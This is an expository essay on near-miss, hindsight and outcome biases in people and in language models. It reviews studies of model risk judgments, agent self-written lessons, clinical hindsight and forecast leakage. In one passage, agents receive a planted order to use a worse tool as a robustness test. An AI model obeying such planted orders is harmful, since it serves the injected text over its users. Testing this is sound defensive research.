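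*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports two studies of storms and floods. In the first, people with information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, whether they were members of the general public or people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. Some chose no insurance at all, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. The second study asked about evacuating from a hurricane and varied the stated probability of damage. The near-miss information still had a strong effect, so people weren't relying on it only because they lacked a probability.

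Whether these people made a mistake depends on how much weight the stated probability deserved. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of damage at 20%, and a homeowner has come through three similar storms without damage. If the 20% deserves as much weight as a record of 100 storms, those three storms should lower it only to 19.4%. If it is a rough guess that deserves as much weight as a record of about five storms, they should lower it to 12.5%, which might reasonably change someone's mind about leaving. When an experiment gives a probability without its source, participants may reasonably treat it as a rough guess.

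Calling a near miss lucky hides the kind of luck involved, which also affects whether people should feel safer afterward. Newswise gives the example of a house saved from a mudslide by the random positions of the trees around it. The trees may have grown there by chance, but if they are still standing, they will protect the house next time too, and the owner is right to feel safer. Newswise also describes a hurricane that turns at the last moment and misses a large city. People can't tell from this how well the city would withstand the next hurricane, so any reassurance they take from it is clearly false.

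### Learning only from losses

Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, notes that new flood insurance policies in the United States rose by 53% in the year after Hurricane Katrina, but fell back to their earlier level by 2008. People may have forgotten the danger, or they may have bought too much insurance while Katrina was frightening them. It is hard to tell which from insurance sales. Meyer also points out that a person who updates rationally won't necessarily buy more protection after a single disaster, however severe.

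Meyer's model of forgetting starts with a homeowner who decides each year whether to put up storm shutters. If a storm comes one year in five and would do $10,000 of damage, shutters costing $1,000 are worth buying every year, because the expected loss without them is $2,000. Now suppose the homeowner learns by trial and error. The probability P of buying shutters this year depends on last year's probability and last year's lesson x:

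P(this year) = α × P(last year) + (1 − α) × x

α sets how slowly the homeowner learns. The lesson x is 1 after a storm and d after a quiet year, where d is the strength of the lesson from only imagining a storm. Meyer's example uses α = 0.6 and d = 0.2. A homeowner who starts with a 36% chance of buying shutters has a 62% chance after a storm, 45% after one quiet year and 35% after two. The long-run average is 36%, although buying is the right choice every time. The average would rise to 100% only if the homeowner learned as much from imagining a loss as from suffering one.

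In Meyer's first experiment, people with money at stake made repeated decisions about protecting themselves from hurricanes. After a period without losses, they tended to spend less on protection, whether no storm had come or their protection had prevented the damage. This was worse than the model, which treats a storm that the shutters withstand as fully informative. In the second experiment, people made lasting improvements to hypothetical homes, so their protection built up over time. It still stayed below the level that would have minimised expected losses, and it peaked only after a series of avoidable losses.

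It isn't a near miss when shutters prevent damage, because the protection worked and the outcome wasn't down to chance. But unlike the insurance figures, the experiments have a known best choice, and people fell short of it. Meyer also describes an experiment by Shafran in which participants knew the exact odds of each gamble but still acted as if the latest results had changed those odds. Since they already knew the odds, updating on evidence can't explain their choices.

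### Two readings of the same event

Tinsley and Dillon, with Matthew Cronin, later argued that whether a near miss alarms or reassures people depends on how they interpret it. In their view, people who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risk, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. The participants ranged from people who knew little about the hazard to people with expertise in it.

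Both descriptions are true of every near miss, so the wording can determine which one people adopt. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum found something similar with the thrown ball, which never reached the target. On average, people never disagreed that it "didn't reach" the target. But the more they agreed that it had "almost reached" the target, the less strongly they agreed that it "didn't reach" it (a correlation of −0.72). People seem to treat the two as competing summaries of what happened.

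These two readings are the resilient and vulnerable near misses described earlier, and they fit the experiments fairly well. People relax when they learn only of a safe outcome, but they relax less or not at all when the description draws attention to the harm. Teigen's cases would count as vulnerable because the harm was obvious and the question was about death.

But the experiments also measured different things. Teigen asked people how probable a harm was, often looking back at a single event. Dillon and Tinsley asked what people would do next, and found that their actions could change while their probability estimates stayed the same. Both results could therefore be true of one person, who says after a skid "I was very likely to die" and drives just as fast the next day, and explaining them would not require two kinds of near miss.

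In *Close encounters*, Dillon also thinks that near misses affect people's sense of danger, or of the possible consequences, more than their judgment of likelihood. If so, a description that emphasizes vulnerability may make an event seem more severe without making it seem more probable, which is another reason to ask about severity and probability separately.

Dillon finds that people who read about a resilient near miss are less likely to protect themselves than people who didn't have that frame. People who read about a vulnerable near miss are more likely to act than those who read about a resilient one. This difference could mean that a vulnerable description causes too much alarm, or that it cancels false reassurance and brings people back to where they would have been without any near miss. Showing that vulnerable near misses alarm people too much therefore requires a group that read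 about no near miss and a benchmark for the right answer.

The descriptions can also give different evidence about the risk. Dillon says that highlighting the harm an event could have caused "adds information". If one version of a hurricane story says that a house was undamaged, and another adds that a tree crushed the car outside, the second contains evidence that the storm was strong. Readers of the second version may be more cautious because they noticed that evidence. In the invented aircraft report, by contrast, extra caution would be a closeness effect.

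### Real storms, roads and farms

Much of the evidence that near misses mostly reassure people comes from one group, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, and results from elsewhere are more mixed. AIHA names these three as the leading researchers and calls the evidence "unequivocal".

The best test outside the laboratory took place in Florida in 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached and then turned away. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas during the five days of the threat, and 255 of them again several months later. Average worry about flooding at home fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Concern about the consequences and estimates of the yearly probability of a flood and of the damage also fell, but these drops were not statistically significant.

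This fits Dillon and Tinsley's finding that near misses change feelings more than stated probabilities, but supports it only weakly. The p-value for the fall in worry was 0.017, which would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a standard correction for testing four measures (0.05 / 4 = 0.0125), although the researchers had predicted the fall. More seriously, they first asked people about their worry while a dangerous hurricane was heading towards them, so worry would probably have fallen afterwards even if the near miss had taught people nothing. To show false reassurance, researchers would need to find that people worried less after Dorian than before it formed.

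Dillon describes an older study of real evacuation decisions by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened later that year, the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions, and Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect. This counts against the idea that any escape makes people careless, but it doesn't refute the laboratory result, because a false alarm after an evacuation differs from a storm that people sat out safely.

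Earthquakes provide a case closer to those studied in the laboratory. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on aftershock warnings following the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, in which residents who had come through the first earthquake without much damage tended to assume that later shocks would also do them little harm. They were probably partly right, because surviving a large earthquake is evidence that a house is sturdy, unless the earthquake weakened it in ways nobody has noticed.

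Terum and Svartdal (2019), in *Lessons learned from accident and near-accident experiences in traffic*, found that drivers did not become more cautious after accidents, and that repeated near-accidents seemed to make them less cautious. Reckless drivers also have more near-accidents, however, so the near-accidents may not have caused the recklessness. The drivers who did become more cautious tended to take personal responsibility and think about how things could have gone better.

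That last detail fits poorly with the theory of resilient and vulnerable near misses. Seeing a near miss as a disaster that almost happened means thinking about how things could have gone worse. But Terum and Svartdal suggest that caution goes with thinking about how they could have gone better, as when a driver thinks "If I had looked in the mirror, there would have been no close call." Perhaps fright alone isn't enough to change people's behaviour, and they also need to see what they should have done.

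Research on farmers is also divided. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier work in which some farmers became more risk-averse after a near miss, while others came to see severe injury as less likely and more within their control. It cites three of the same studies for both findings, so results may differ within studies as well as between them. It also reports that any extra caution can fade with time, so findings may depend on how soon after the near miss researchers question farmers.

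Controlled experiments provide good evidence that a harmless near miss can make people less cautious, and that the effect depends on how the near miss is described. They don't justify AIHA's confidence about how people usually respond in real life.

### What a human-like model would do

These findings lead to different predictions for a language model, some of which conflict. Each row of the table changes one thing about a report and gives the answer that would resemble the human result.

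| What changes in the report | What a human-like model would do |
|---|---|
| The last sentence is calm or alarming, and the facts stay the same | State a higher probability of a collision after the alarming sentence |
| The aircraft narrowly miss or they collide, and the model estimates how likely a collision had been beforehand | Sometimes state a higher probability when they miss |
| A paragraph about an earlier harmless near miss is present or absent | Recommend fewer precautions when it is present, perhaps with no change in the stated probability |
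| The near miss is described as resilient or vulnerable | Recommend more precautions when it is vulnerable |
| The same near miss happens where the safety record is good or bad | Be readier to say that a collision "almost happened" where the record is good |

Only the first row directly tests closeness, and it goes slightly beyond the human evidence because Teigen's comparisons changed more than the wording. The fourth row could also test closeness directly if its two descriptions contain the same facts.

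In the second row, the proximity heuristic and hindsight bias have opposite effects. A model with hindsight bias would give the higher probability when the aircraft collide. If a model gave the same probability in both cases, it could have neither bias, or the two could have cancelled out.

The third row needs two questions, one about probability and one about what to do. If Dillon and Tinsley are right, a researcher who asks only for a probability could miss the human error entirely. A model that lowered its probability after reading about a near miss wouldn't be copying their participants very closely, and the change might be justified. As the example of 1,000 operations showed, someone who already knows the rate of dangerous events can be right to lower their estimate slightly. But one more harmless event in a record that long could not justify halving it.

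## Outcome and hindsight effects in language models

Several researchers have tested language models with something like the table's second comparison, in which the same conduct ends either in harm or safely. These experiments can show whether luck affects a model's judgment of risk or of the people involved. They can't isolate the effect of how close harm came, and the safe version usually gives no hint that harm was close.

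### One story, two endings

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) give the example of two friends, John and Paul, who drive home equally drunk. John hits a pedestrian, and Paul gets home without incident. They note that people often blame John more, partly because the accident makes a bad outcome seem more likely in hindsight. Paul's drive was a near miss if chance kept pedestrians out of his way, but the example doesn't say how close he came to hitting anyone.

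Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. Harmful outcomes made people judge in hindsight that harm had been more probable, and this led them to see more negligence and guilt. Kneer and Machery (2018), in *No luck for moral luck*, had already traced the effect of outcomes on moral judgments to differing probability judgments, at least when each participant saw only one outcome.

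In one of the ten experiments, participants estimated the probability of harm before they learned how the story ended. Some then read that harm followed, and others read that it didn't. Both groups rated the probability again, and also rated the main character's recklessness, negligence, blame, deserved punishment and reasons for expecting no harm. The groups' first estimates were about the same, but their later ratings of probability, negligence, blame and punishment all differed significantly. The largest difference between the group averages was 0.83 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

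Almeida and colleagues put the same story and questions to four models from 2023: GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 Chat 70b and Gemini Pro. They ran each model 100 times. As in the human experiment, they asked for the first estimates before revealing the outcome, and they kept those estimates in the conversation afterwards. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all six later ratings still depended on the outcome, with effects from d = 1.43 to d = 5.97. For Gemini Pro, only the two probability ratings did (d = 3.00 and 2.70).

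### Why the models' effects look so large

Developers have long since replaced all four models, so these results are history. They are also less dramatic than they look.

Cohen's d is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, so the same difference gives a larger d when answers vary less. The models' answers had an average standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 1.62 for people. The difference that gave people a d of 0.83 would give about 1.5 at the models' average standard deviation, which is slightly more than the smallest of the models' significant effects. The largest is four times that size, so less varied answers probably don't fully explain the models' larger effects. Almeida and colleagues also found that the ending affected people's and models' raw ratings differently.

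The spread in people's answers mostly reflects disagreement between individuals, whereas a hundred runs of one model on one prompt differ because the software picks each word partly at random. Researchers control how random the picking is, and Almeida and colleagues deliberately chose settings that gave varied answers. Less randomness would probably have raised d even if the model's typical judgments had stayed the same.

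Many answers were also unusable, often because they contained too many numbers or none. GPT-4 gave 99 usable answers out of 100, Claude 2.1 gave 77, Llama 2 gave 54 and Gemini Pro gave 28. If one ending led to more unusable answers than the other, the remaining answers may not be comparable. Llama 2's results may have had this problem, because its first estimates differed significantly between the two groups even though it gave them before the prompt revealed the outcome. GPT-4's result is therefore the most trustworthy, and it fits the outcome bias that GPT-4 showed in the medical test described earlier.

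A higher probability after harm isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Suppose a reader's first estimate is 10%, with the same uncertainty as the Beta(1,9) belief in the earlier example. One accident should raise it to 2/11, or 18%, and one safe ending should lower it to 1/11, or 9%. The two groups' estimates would then differ by nine percentage points without any bias. Nobes and Panagiotaki ask a similar question about people: whether hindsight bias or more rational updating best explains the effects of outcomes on moral judgments. Baron and Hershey avoided the problem by stating the odds of the operation. If a prompt states that 8% of patients die, one death is not a good reason for a model to change that figure.

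### Both endings at once

In another of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, each participant saw both endings before answering, and the effects were much smaller. Apart from the effects on blame and punishment, the largest was d = 0.26, for negligence. This suggests that people mostly don't think the ending should change the probability, and that those who saw only one ending weren't aware of its influence. The result isn't decisive, though, because someone who sees two endings to one story can tell that the experimenter made them up, and so has no reason to treat either as evidence.

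GPT-4 showed a more extreme version of the human pattern. When it saw both endings, its ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between them, and it put the objective probability of harm at 50% for both in all 99 usable runs. It still assigned far more blame and punishment when harm followed, which a changed estimate of the odds can't explain. The harsher judgment may not be an error, since many legal systems punish a drunk driver who kills someone more severely than one who gets home safely.

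The results for the other models differed. In Claude 2.1, showing both endings reduced the effect on negligence from 5.77 to 1.73, which is still very large, but increased the effect on blame from 4.47 to 6.37. In Llama 2, it increased every effect except the one on subjective probability, which is how likely the harm should have seemed to the main character. Gemini Pro showed no significant effects, but it gave only 27 usable answers.

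A safety office would normally give a model only the actual ending, so the experiments with one ending are the better guide to how a model would treat an incident report. Going by their results, an old model would have rated the controller in the invented incident as less negligent because the aircraft missed each other, and might also have given a lower probability of a collision. The results don't show whether "450 feet" would have sounded safer or more dangerous to the model than "two and a half seconds earlier".

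### Current models told to ignore the outcome

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, An-Sheng Jhang tested current models for hindsight bias using 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. To give an invented example, a man leaves ice cream in a warm car, and one possible result is that it melts. The model first estimated how likely a result was. In a separate session, Jhang told it that the result had happened, but to set this aside and reconstruct the prediction from the situation alone. A model with hindsight bias would give a higher estimate in the second session.

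GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower estimates instead, Gemini at both levels of reasoning effort Jhang tested. By the statistical bounds, the average was at least 1.2 percentage points below the original estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Claude, and 0.3 and 2.4 for Gemini at low and high effort. The models may have corrected for the outcome too strongly, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause. Jhang treats the decreases as descriptive because the planned test was for increases.

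In a third version, Jhang kept the question about the past but dropped the instruction to set the outcome aside. Without that instruction, Claude's estimates were 3.9 points higher and Gemini's at high effort were 0.9 points higher. When Jhang asked Gemini at high effort for five weighted estimates instead of one, its shift after learning the outcome rose by about four points. A study that uses only one question format can therefore miss an effect of this size or create one.

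These results don't support the idea that current models show hindsight effects as large as those in 2023, but they don't prove that newer models have overcome the bias. Jhang's situations come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training. Those situations also don't have to involve anyone at fault, whereas Kneer and Skoczeń's story had a person to blame. Almeida and colleagues never told their models to ignore the ending.

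### Lessons from a chance failure

Luck can also affect what a model does next. Some agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) write a short lesson after each run and read it before the next. If a run fails by chance, the lesson may warn against a sound decision. Nakayashiki tested this in October 2026 with the 256 invented tasks mentioned earlier.

In a sample task, an agent has to export sales records every night and can use either of two tools. In the log, one tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. The agent used the better tool on the previous run, and the tool failed with a temporary error. Counting that failure, the better tool has succeeded in 202 of 241 runs, or 84%, compared with 60% for the other. Nakayashiki built every task so that the better tool would stay better after any single further result.

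The model wrote its lesson following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published system for agents that learn from experience. A fresh session then read the log and the result of the previous run, along with one saved note, which was either the lesson or something else, such as a true but irrelevant fact. The session named the tool it would call first, without running it. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers in all.

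After a chance failure of the better tool, as noted earlier, sessions named the worse one 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% with an irrelevant note. To make sure that this was not a general effect of reading lessons, Nakayashiki also compared the sessions after a success, when both rates were 0.1%. The main measure was the difference between the two increases:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

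The 95% interval ran from 9.7 to 12.6. The results with the irrelevant note show that the failure alone made little difference. The lesson alone also had little effect. When it followed a report that the better tool had just succeeded, the models named the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. It took both the failure and the lesson to mislead the models, but no session included a plain restatement of the failure, so it isn't clear whether the lesson's advice caused the errors or the models simply reacted to reading about the failure twice.

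Not all of the 11.2 points are clear errors. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the logs with a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half without one. In the logs without the statement, a failure could be a sign that the better tool had developed a fault, much as the safety office should suspect the silent alarm. But models in the sessions with an irrelevant note hardly ever switched after the same failure, and the lesson contained no further evidence about the tools.

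The models also varied widely around the average. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 always chose the better tool in the four situations behind the main measure. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points, which didn't pass all of Nakayashiki's tests. The other six models were clearly affected. The table shows how often each of these six named the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance, as a percentage of sessions. The last two columns are for lessons that the models wrote under altered instructions.

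| Model | Standard lesson | Irrelevant note | Lesson after a note on judging decisions | Lesson from one instruction for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

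One alteration added three sentences to the standard instructions. They told the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as proof either way, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. Across all eleven models, this lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same instruction after successes and failures, and let the writer say that nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither alteration worked for Mistral Large 4.

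The second alteration points to a possible cause. ReasoningBank uses different instructions after a failure, which direct the writer to work out why the run failed and how to prevent the same failure in future. These instructions presuppose that something needed fixing, as do incident forms with questions about what went wrong and how to prevent a recurrence. But the alteration changed two things at once, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Nakayashiki also didn't test whether either alteration would stop a model from learning when a failure does indicate a fault. A model that had learned to dismiss every failure as chance would be dangerous if it did so with the silent alarm.

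Some lessons misled without naming the wrong tool. In three printed examples, the lesson advised switching tools after an error within a run, but the model reading it applied this to its first choice on a new run. Grok 4.7's lessons from these failures never named the worse tool, but still led its sessions to choose it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons and never chose it. One of its lessons described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Because each model read only its own lessons, the results don't show whether Claude wrote better lessons or read them more carefully.

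General resistance to bad advice doesn't explain the differences either. Nakayashiki also planted an order to use the worse tool first, without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never named the worse tool after reading the order, and Grok 4.7 did so in only 4 of 1,024 answers, yet both were misled by lessons they had written themselves.

### Lucky successes

The case where the agent used the worse tool and it happened to work more closely resembles a reassuring near miss. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people rated a manager whose mission escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission simply succeeded. A model with the same weakness might write a lesson in favour of the worse tool and then choose it again.

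After the worse tool had a lucky success, models hardly ever named it, doing so in 0.4% of sessions with the lesson and 0.3% of sessions with an irrelevant note. The main measure, calculated as before, was 0.2 percentage points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to showing an effect, naming the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

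Lucky escapes may still reassure models when the right choice is less obvious than it was here. The log gave the success rates of both tools, which differed by at least 15 percentage points. Success was also unremarkable for the worse tool, which worked 50% to 70% of the time. The models did better than the people in Shafran's gambling experiment, who also knew the odds, but most incident reports don't give the failure rate of each available choice. The scripts also gave a reason for choosing the better tool and none for choosing the worse one, which may have made the lucky choice less persuasive.

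No script said that the worse tool had almost failed, so closeness to failure did not affect this result either. A direct test would change only how the success is described. The export would finish "with two seconds to spare" in one version and "two seconds before the connection dropped" in the other.

### Hindsight in medical records

Medical decisions are a more realistic test case, because doctors decide with partial information and researchers later see the whole record. Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*. According to Nakayashiki's summary, models' judgments shifted in a hindsight-sensitive way when the models saw a patient's complete timeline.

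Whether a shift of this kind is an error depends on the question the model is answering. Suppose a patient has a mild fever on Monday, and a blood test on Tuesday shows a serious infection. The result is excellent evidence of how ill the patient was on Monday, and a model would be reasoning well if it used the result to estimate that. It would be showing hindsight bias if it used the result to judge what a doctor should have concluded on Monday, before the test was done.

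*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a test of the second kind. Clinical AI systems receive all the objective evidence in a case and are asked what they would decide at an earlier point. A separate check looks for reasons that depend on later evidence. This check requires knowing exactly what evidence the system received, because a test result that was unavailable at the earlier point may come from later in the record or be made up. The count is a lower bound because it includes only explicit uses of later evidence. For example, a system asked about Monday could raise its estimate because of Tuesday's blood test but give only Monday's fever as its reason.

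Hindsight can also enter through the text a model is given, even if the model judges that text perfectly. The cases in tests of how well models diagnose patients usually come from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four small models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right 25.4% of the time with information from the patient's arrival, 39.7% with a summary of the kind that such tests use, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge notes.

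Removing the names of diagnoses barely changed these gaps, because the clues lay in other words, such as "melena" (black stools, which point to bleeding in the gut). A patient might have reported this on arrival, or a doctor might have thought it worth writing down because they already knew about the bleeding. The hospital data contain no notes from the first bedside conversation, so there is no way to tell which happened. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

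Hindsight also affects incident reports. An investigator who knows that two aircraft nearly collided will write about the alarm that failed to sound and leave out many ordinary details of the same afternoon. The danger then looks more obvious in the report than it did to the controller at the time. A model that reads the report and rates the controller as careless may be picking up the investigator's hindsight from the text rather than applying a bias learned in training. If so, changing the model wouldn't fix the problem.

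Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, found that GPT-5.5 was much better at recognising important evidence than at looking for it. The model had to diagnose patients by asking for one piece of evidence at a time. After three requests, it was right in 33.1% of cases. Ling then showed it the completed case, without the official diagnosis, and had it pick out the most useful facts. A fresh session that read the first three of these was right in 73.5% of cases. Part of the gap arose because some requests produced nothing new, but with equal numbers of facts, accuracy was still only 33.1% when the model requested the evidence, compared with 63.0% when it read the selected facts.

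Ling uses "hindsight" to mean a skill, and the experiment doesn't measure hindsight bias, but it does show why a model could be prone to that bias. GPT-5.5 could point out the decisive fact in a finished case but often failed to ask for it when it mattered. So if a model reads a finished incident report and identifies the warning that everyone missed, this is weak evidence that the controller should have noticed it, because the model might well have missed it too.

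### When the model remembers the ending

In all the hindsight experiments so far, the researcher decided whether to reveal the outcome. When the event is real, the model's training text may already include the outcome. On 28 July 2020, news broke that Kodak would receive a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose 318% the next day. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a model that rated the loan as good news for Kodak's share price, with a confidence of 1.0. The model may have inferred this from the value of the loan, or it may have drawn on the widespread newspaper coverage of the rise, which its training text probably included.

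Leakage occurs when information from after an event reaches a judgment that should depend only on what people knew before it. It differs from hindsight bias because it concerns how the outcome reached the model rather than how the model judges it, and it can make a model look better instead of worse. Suppose 10 of 100 old incidents led to an accident. A forecaster who can't tell them apart gives each a probability of 10%, for an average squared error of 0.09. A model that has memorized the outcomes could give 95% to the ten accidents and 5% to the rest, for an error of 0.0025. The lower error would come from memorization, which would not help the model predict the outcomes of next year's incidents.

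Telling the model to use only what was known at the time may not help, because the instruction doesn't remove anything from its memory. It also requires the model to know when it learned each fact. In Jhang's experiment, the model could at least see which sentence to ignore.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a way to measure whether a model responds as though it remembers an outcome. The researchers ask which way a company's shares moved on a given date, without giving the news or the result, and allow only the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". The score is the total probability that the model assigns to "up" and "down". If it assigns 70% to "up" and 25% to "down", the score is 0.95, so it responds as though it knows the outcome. A score near zero means that it assigns almost all the probability to "unknown". A model with a high score may still be wrong about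 the outcome, and a vague memory could affect a forecast even when the score is low.

Another approach is to check the reasons a model gives for leaks, meaning knowledge from after the date in question. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits those reasons into separate claims, checks each for leaks, and weights it by how much it mattered to the decision. Like the clinical check, this method can't detect later knowledge that a model uses but doesn't mention.

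Records can reveal an outcome to a model that has no memory of it. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether 675 cancer drug trials would be completed, of which 166 stopped early. The public register shows how many patients each trial enrolled. This number is a plan when the trial is first registered, but staff later replace it with the actual figure. A trial that stops early may have enrolled far fewer patients than planned, so a model that reads today's entry could infer the outcome from the enrollment number. The researchers retrieved every dated version of each entry to see which details could change after the outcome. They also show that the date on which a trial's results first appeared is a poor way to test whether a model remembers the outcome. One likely reason is that news of a cancelled trial can spread well before anyone posts its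 official results.

For near misses, leakage could raise or lower the risk a model states. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank during launch and struck one of its booster rockets, but the shuttle returned safely. A few months later, foam from the same part of the tank fatally damaged Columbia. If a model were given the report on Atlantis and asked how dangerous the foam was, it might give a high answer because of the evidence in the report, a tendency to rate risk higher after a near miss, or training data about Columbia. If the near miss were obscure and no accident followed, the model might give a low answer because it had learned in training, or assumed, that nothing went wrong later.

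A model can't remember an invented incident, which is one advantage of Nakayashiki's made-up tools and of the aircraft report used here, but its training data can still influence its judgment. Newspapers and accident investigators write far more about alarms that failed to sound before a crash than about those that failed to sound before an ordinary landing. A model trained on these accounts may expect a crash after the words "no alarm sounded", even when the incident is invented.

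## Vivid, recent and emotive details in model risk judgments

A writer can make an accident seem close without giving any evidence that it was probable, by including a vivid detail, dwelling on a recent event, writing with fear or anger, or choosing "almost crashed" over "landed safely". Researchers have tested how language models respond to something like each of these. None of the experiments below used a near miss or asked for a numerical probability of an accident. They recorded choices, advice or ratings on a short scale, so they can show that such details sway a model, but not how much they would change a probability it gave.

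### Vivid detail

People tend to judge an event more probable when they can easily think of examples of it. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. It is closely related to the proximity heuristic, because a crash that nearly happened is easy to imagine.

*The Bias is in the Details* tested 45 models for this bias with multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. In one, the user has just heard about a plane crash and wonders whether to fly. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, advised flying because crashes are so rare. The share of answers that did not show the bias ranged from 49% for a very small Qwen model to 98% for OpenAI's o4-mini. The average was 72% with the barest prompts and about 87% with more detailed ones, some of which asked for an objective and accurate answer. The models resisted this bias better than most of the other seven biases in the study.

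The story about the crash carried almost no information, because one more crash hardly changes the safety record of millions of flights. But the test had no version without the story, so it can't show that the story caused the biased answers. A tiny model that picked its answers almost at random would have scored poorly with or without the story. The good scores may not carry over to incident reports, because training data repeatedly includes the claim that flying is safer than driving, but no similar claim about one particular stretch of airspace.

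For *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni, Omar and their colleagues wrote 100 medical cases, each in two versions, with and without a vivid detail. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, and the intended diagnosis is a respiratory infection. The version with the detail adds that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, which brings malaria to mind. In both versions, 22 models had to pick from the same four diagnoses. Forty-seven clinicians, including eight medical students, answered 21 of the cases.

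On those 21 cases, the models chose the tempting diagnosis in 1.4% of their answers without the added detail and 84.9% with it. The clinicians chose it in 2.0% of their answers without the detail and 27.8% with it. With the detail, every model chose it more often than the clinicians did, with rates ranging from 53.6% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemma 4 26B.

The test conditions may explain part of the gap. Each clinician answered 24 cases in a row, half of them with an added detail, and some may have noticed the pattern. The researchers gave the models each case separately, with reasoning turned off. The effect was also unusually large on the 21 shared cases. Across all 100 cases, the detail raised the three strongest models' rate from 22.6% to 50.7%, which is still a large increase but about half their increase on the shared cases.

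The trip to Nigeria is real evidence, unlike the plane crash. If malaria causes one in 1,000 illnesses like this man's, and the trip multiplies the odds by 100, the probability of malaria should rise to about 9%. A doctor would be right to order a test and to say that a respiratory infection is still more probable. The experiment recorded only the top choice, so it would have missed a sensible rise from 0.1% to 9% and can't show how far past 9% the models went.

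It also depends on the researchers being right about which diagnosis is most probable once the detail is added. Physicians on the team checked this and revised or dropped cases in which the detail might have made the tempting answer correct. As outside support, the researchers point out that clinicians gave the intended answer 86.3% of the time, but that figure is for the versions without the detail. With the detail, it was 54.6%. The malaria case is debatable, since doctors commonly learn to treat a fever after a trip to West Africa as malaria until a test rules it out. But that rule is about what to check first, and a dangerous disease can be worth checking for first even if it isn't the most likely.

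The researchers also varied the instructions. The table shows how often the three strongest models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) chose the tempting diagnosis across all 100 cases.

| Instruction | Without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most probable diagnosis | 22.6% | 50.7% |
| Put base rates and the full picture first | 15.9% | 25.6% |
| Avoid missing rare or serious diagnoses | 42.2% | 73.5% |

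The instruction about base rates worked well. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the intended diagnosis in 75% of cases whether or not the detail was there. But the instruction listed travel, animal exposure and family history among the details that shouldn't usually decide the diagnosis, which comes close to telling the model which detail to discount. The researchers had also removed the cases in which the detail should have changed the answer, so it is unknown how many real malaria patients a model with this instruction would miss.

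A model that picked the most dangerous diagnosis may have been following the instruction about serious diagnoses, which did not ask for the most probable one. A model that assesses incidents, if instructed to catch anything that could be catastrophic, might also give answers that reflect potential severity more than probability.

### The latest outcome

The date of a near miss can be evidence about risk. If 10 of the 40 close passes in the invented airspace had happened last month, the rate might be rising. If all 40 were spread evenly over the ten years, a pass from last week would be no better evidence of danger than one from last spring.

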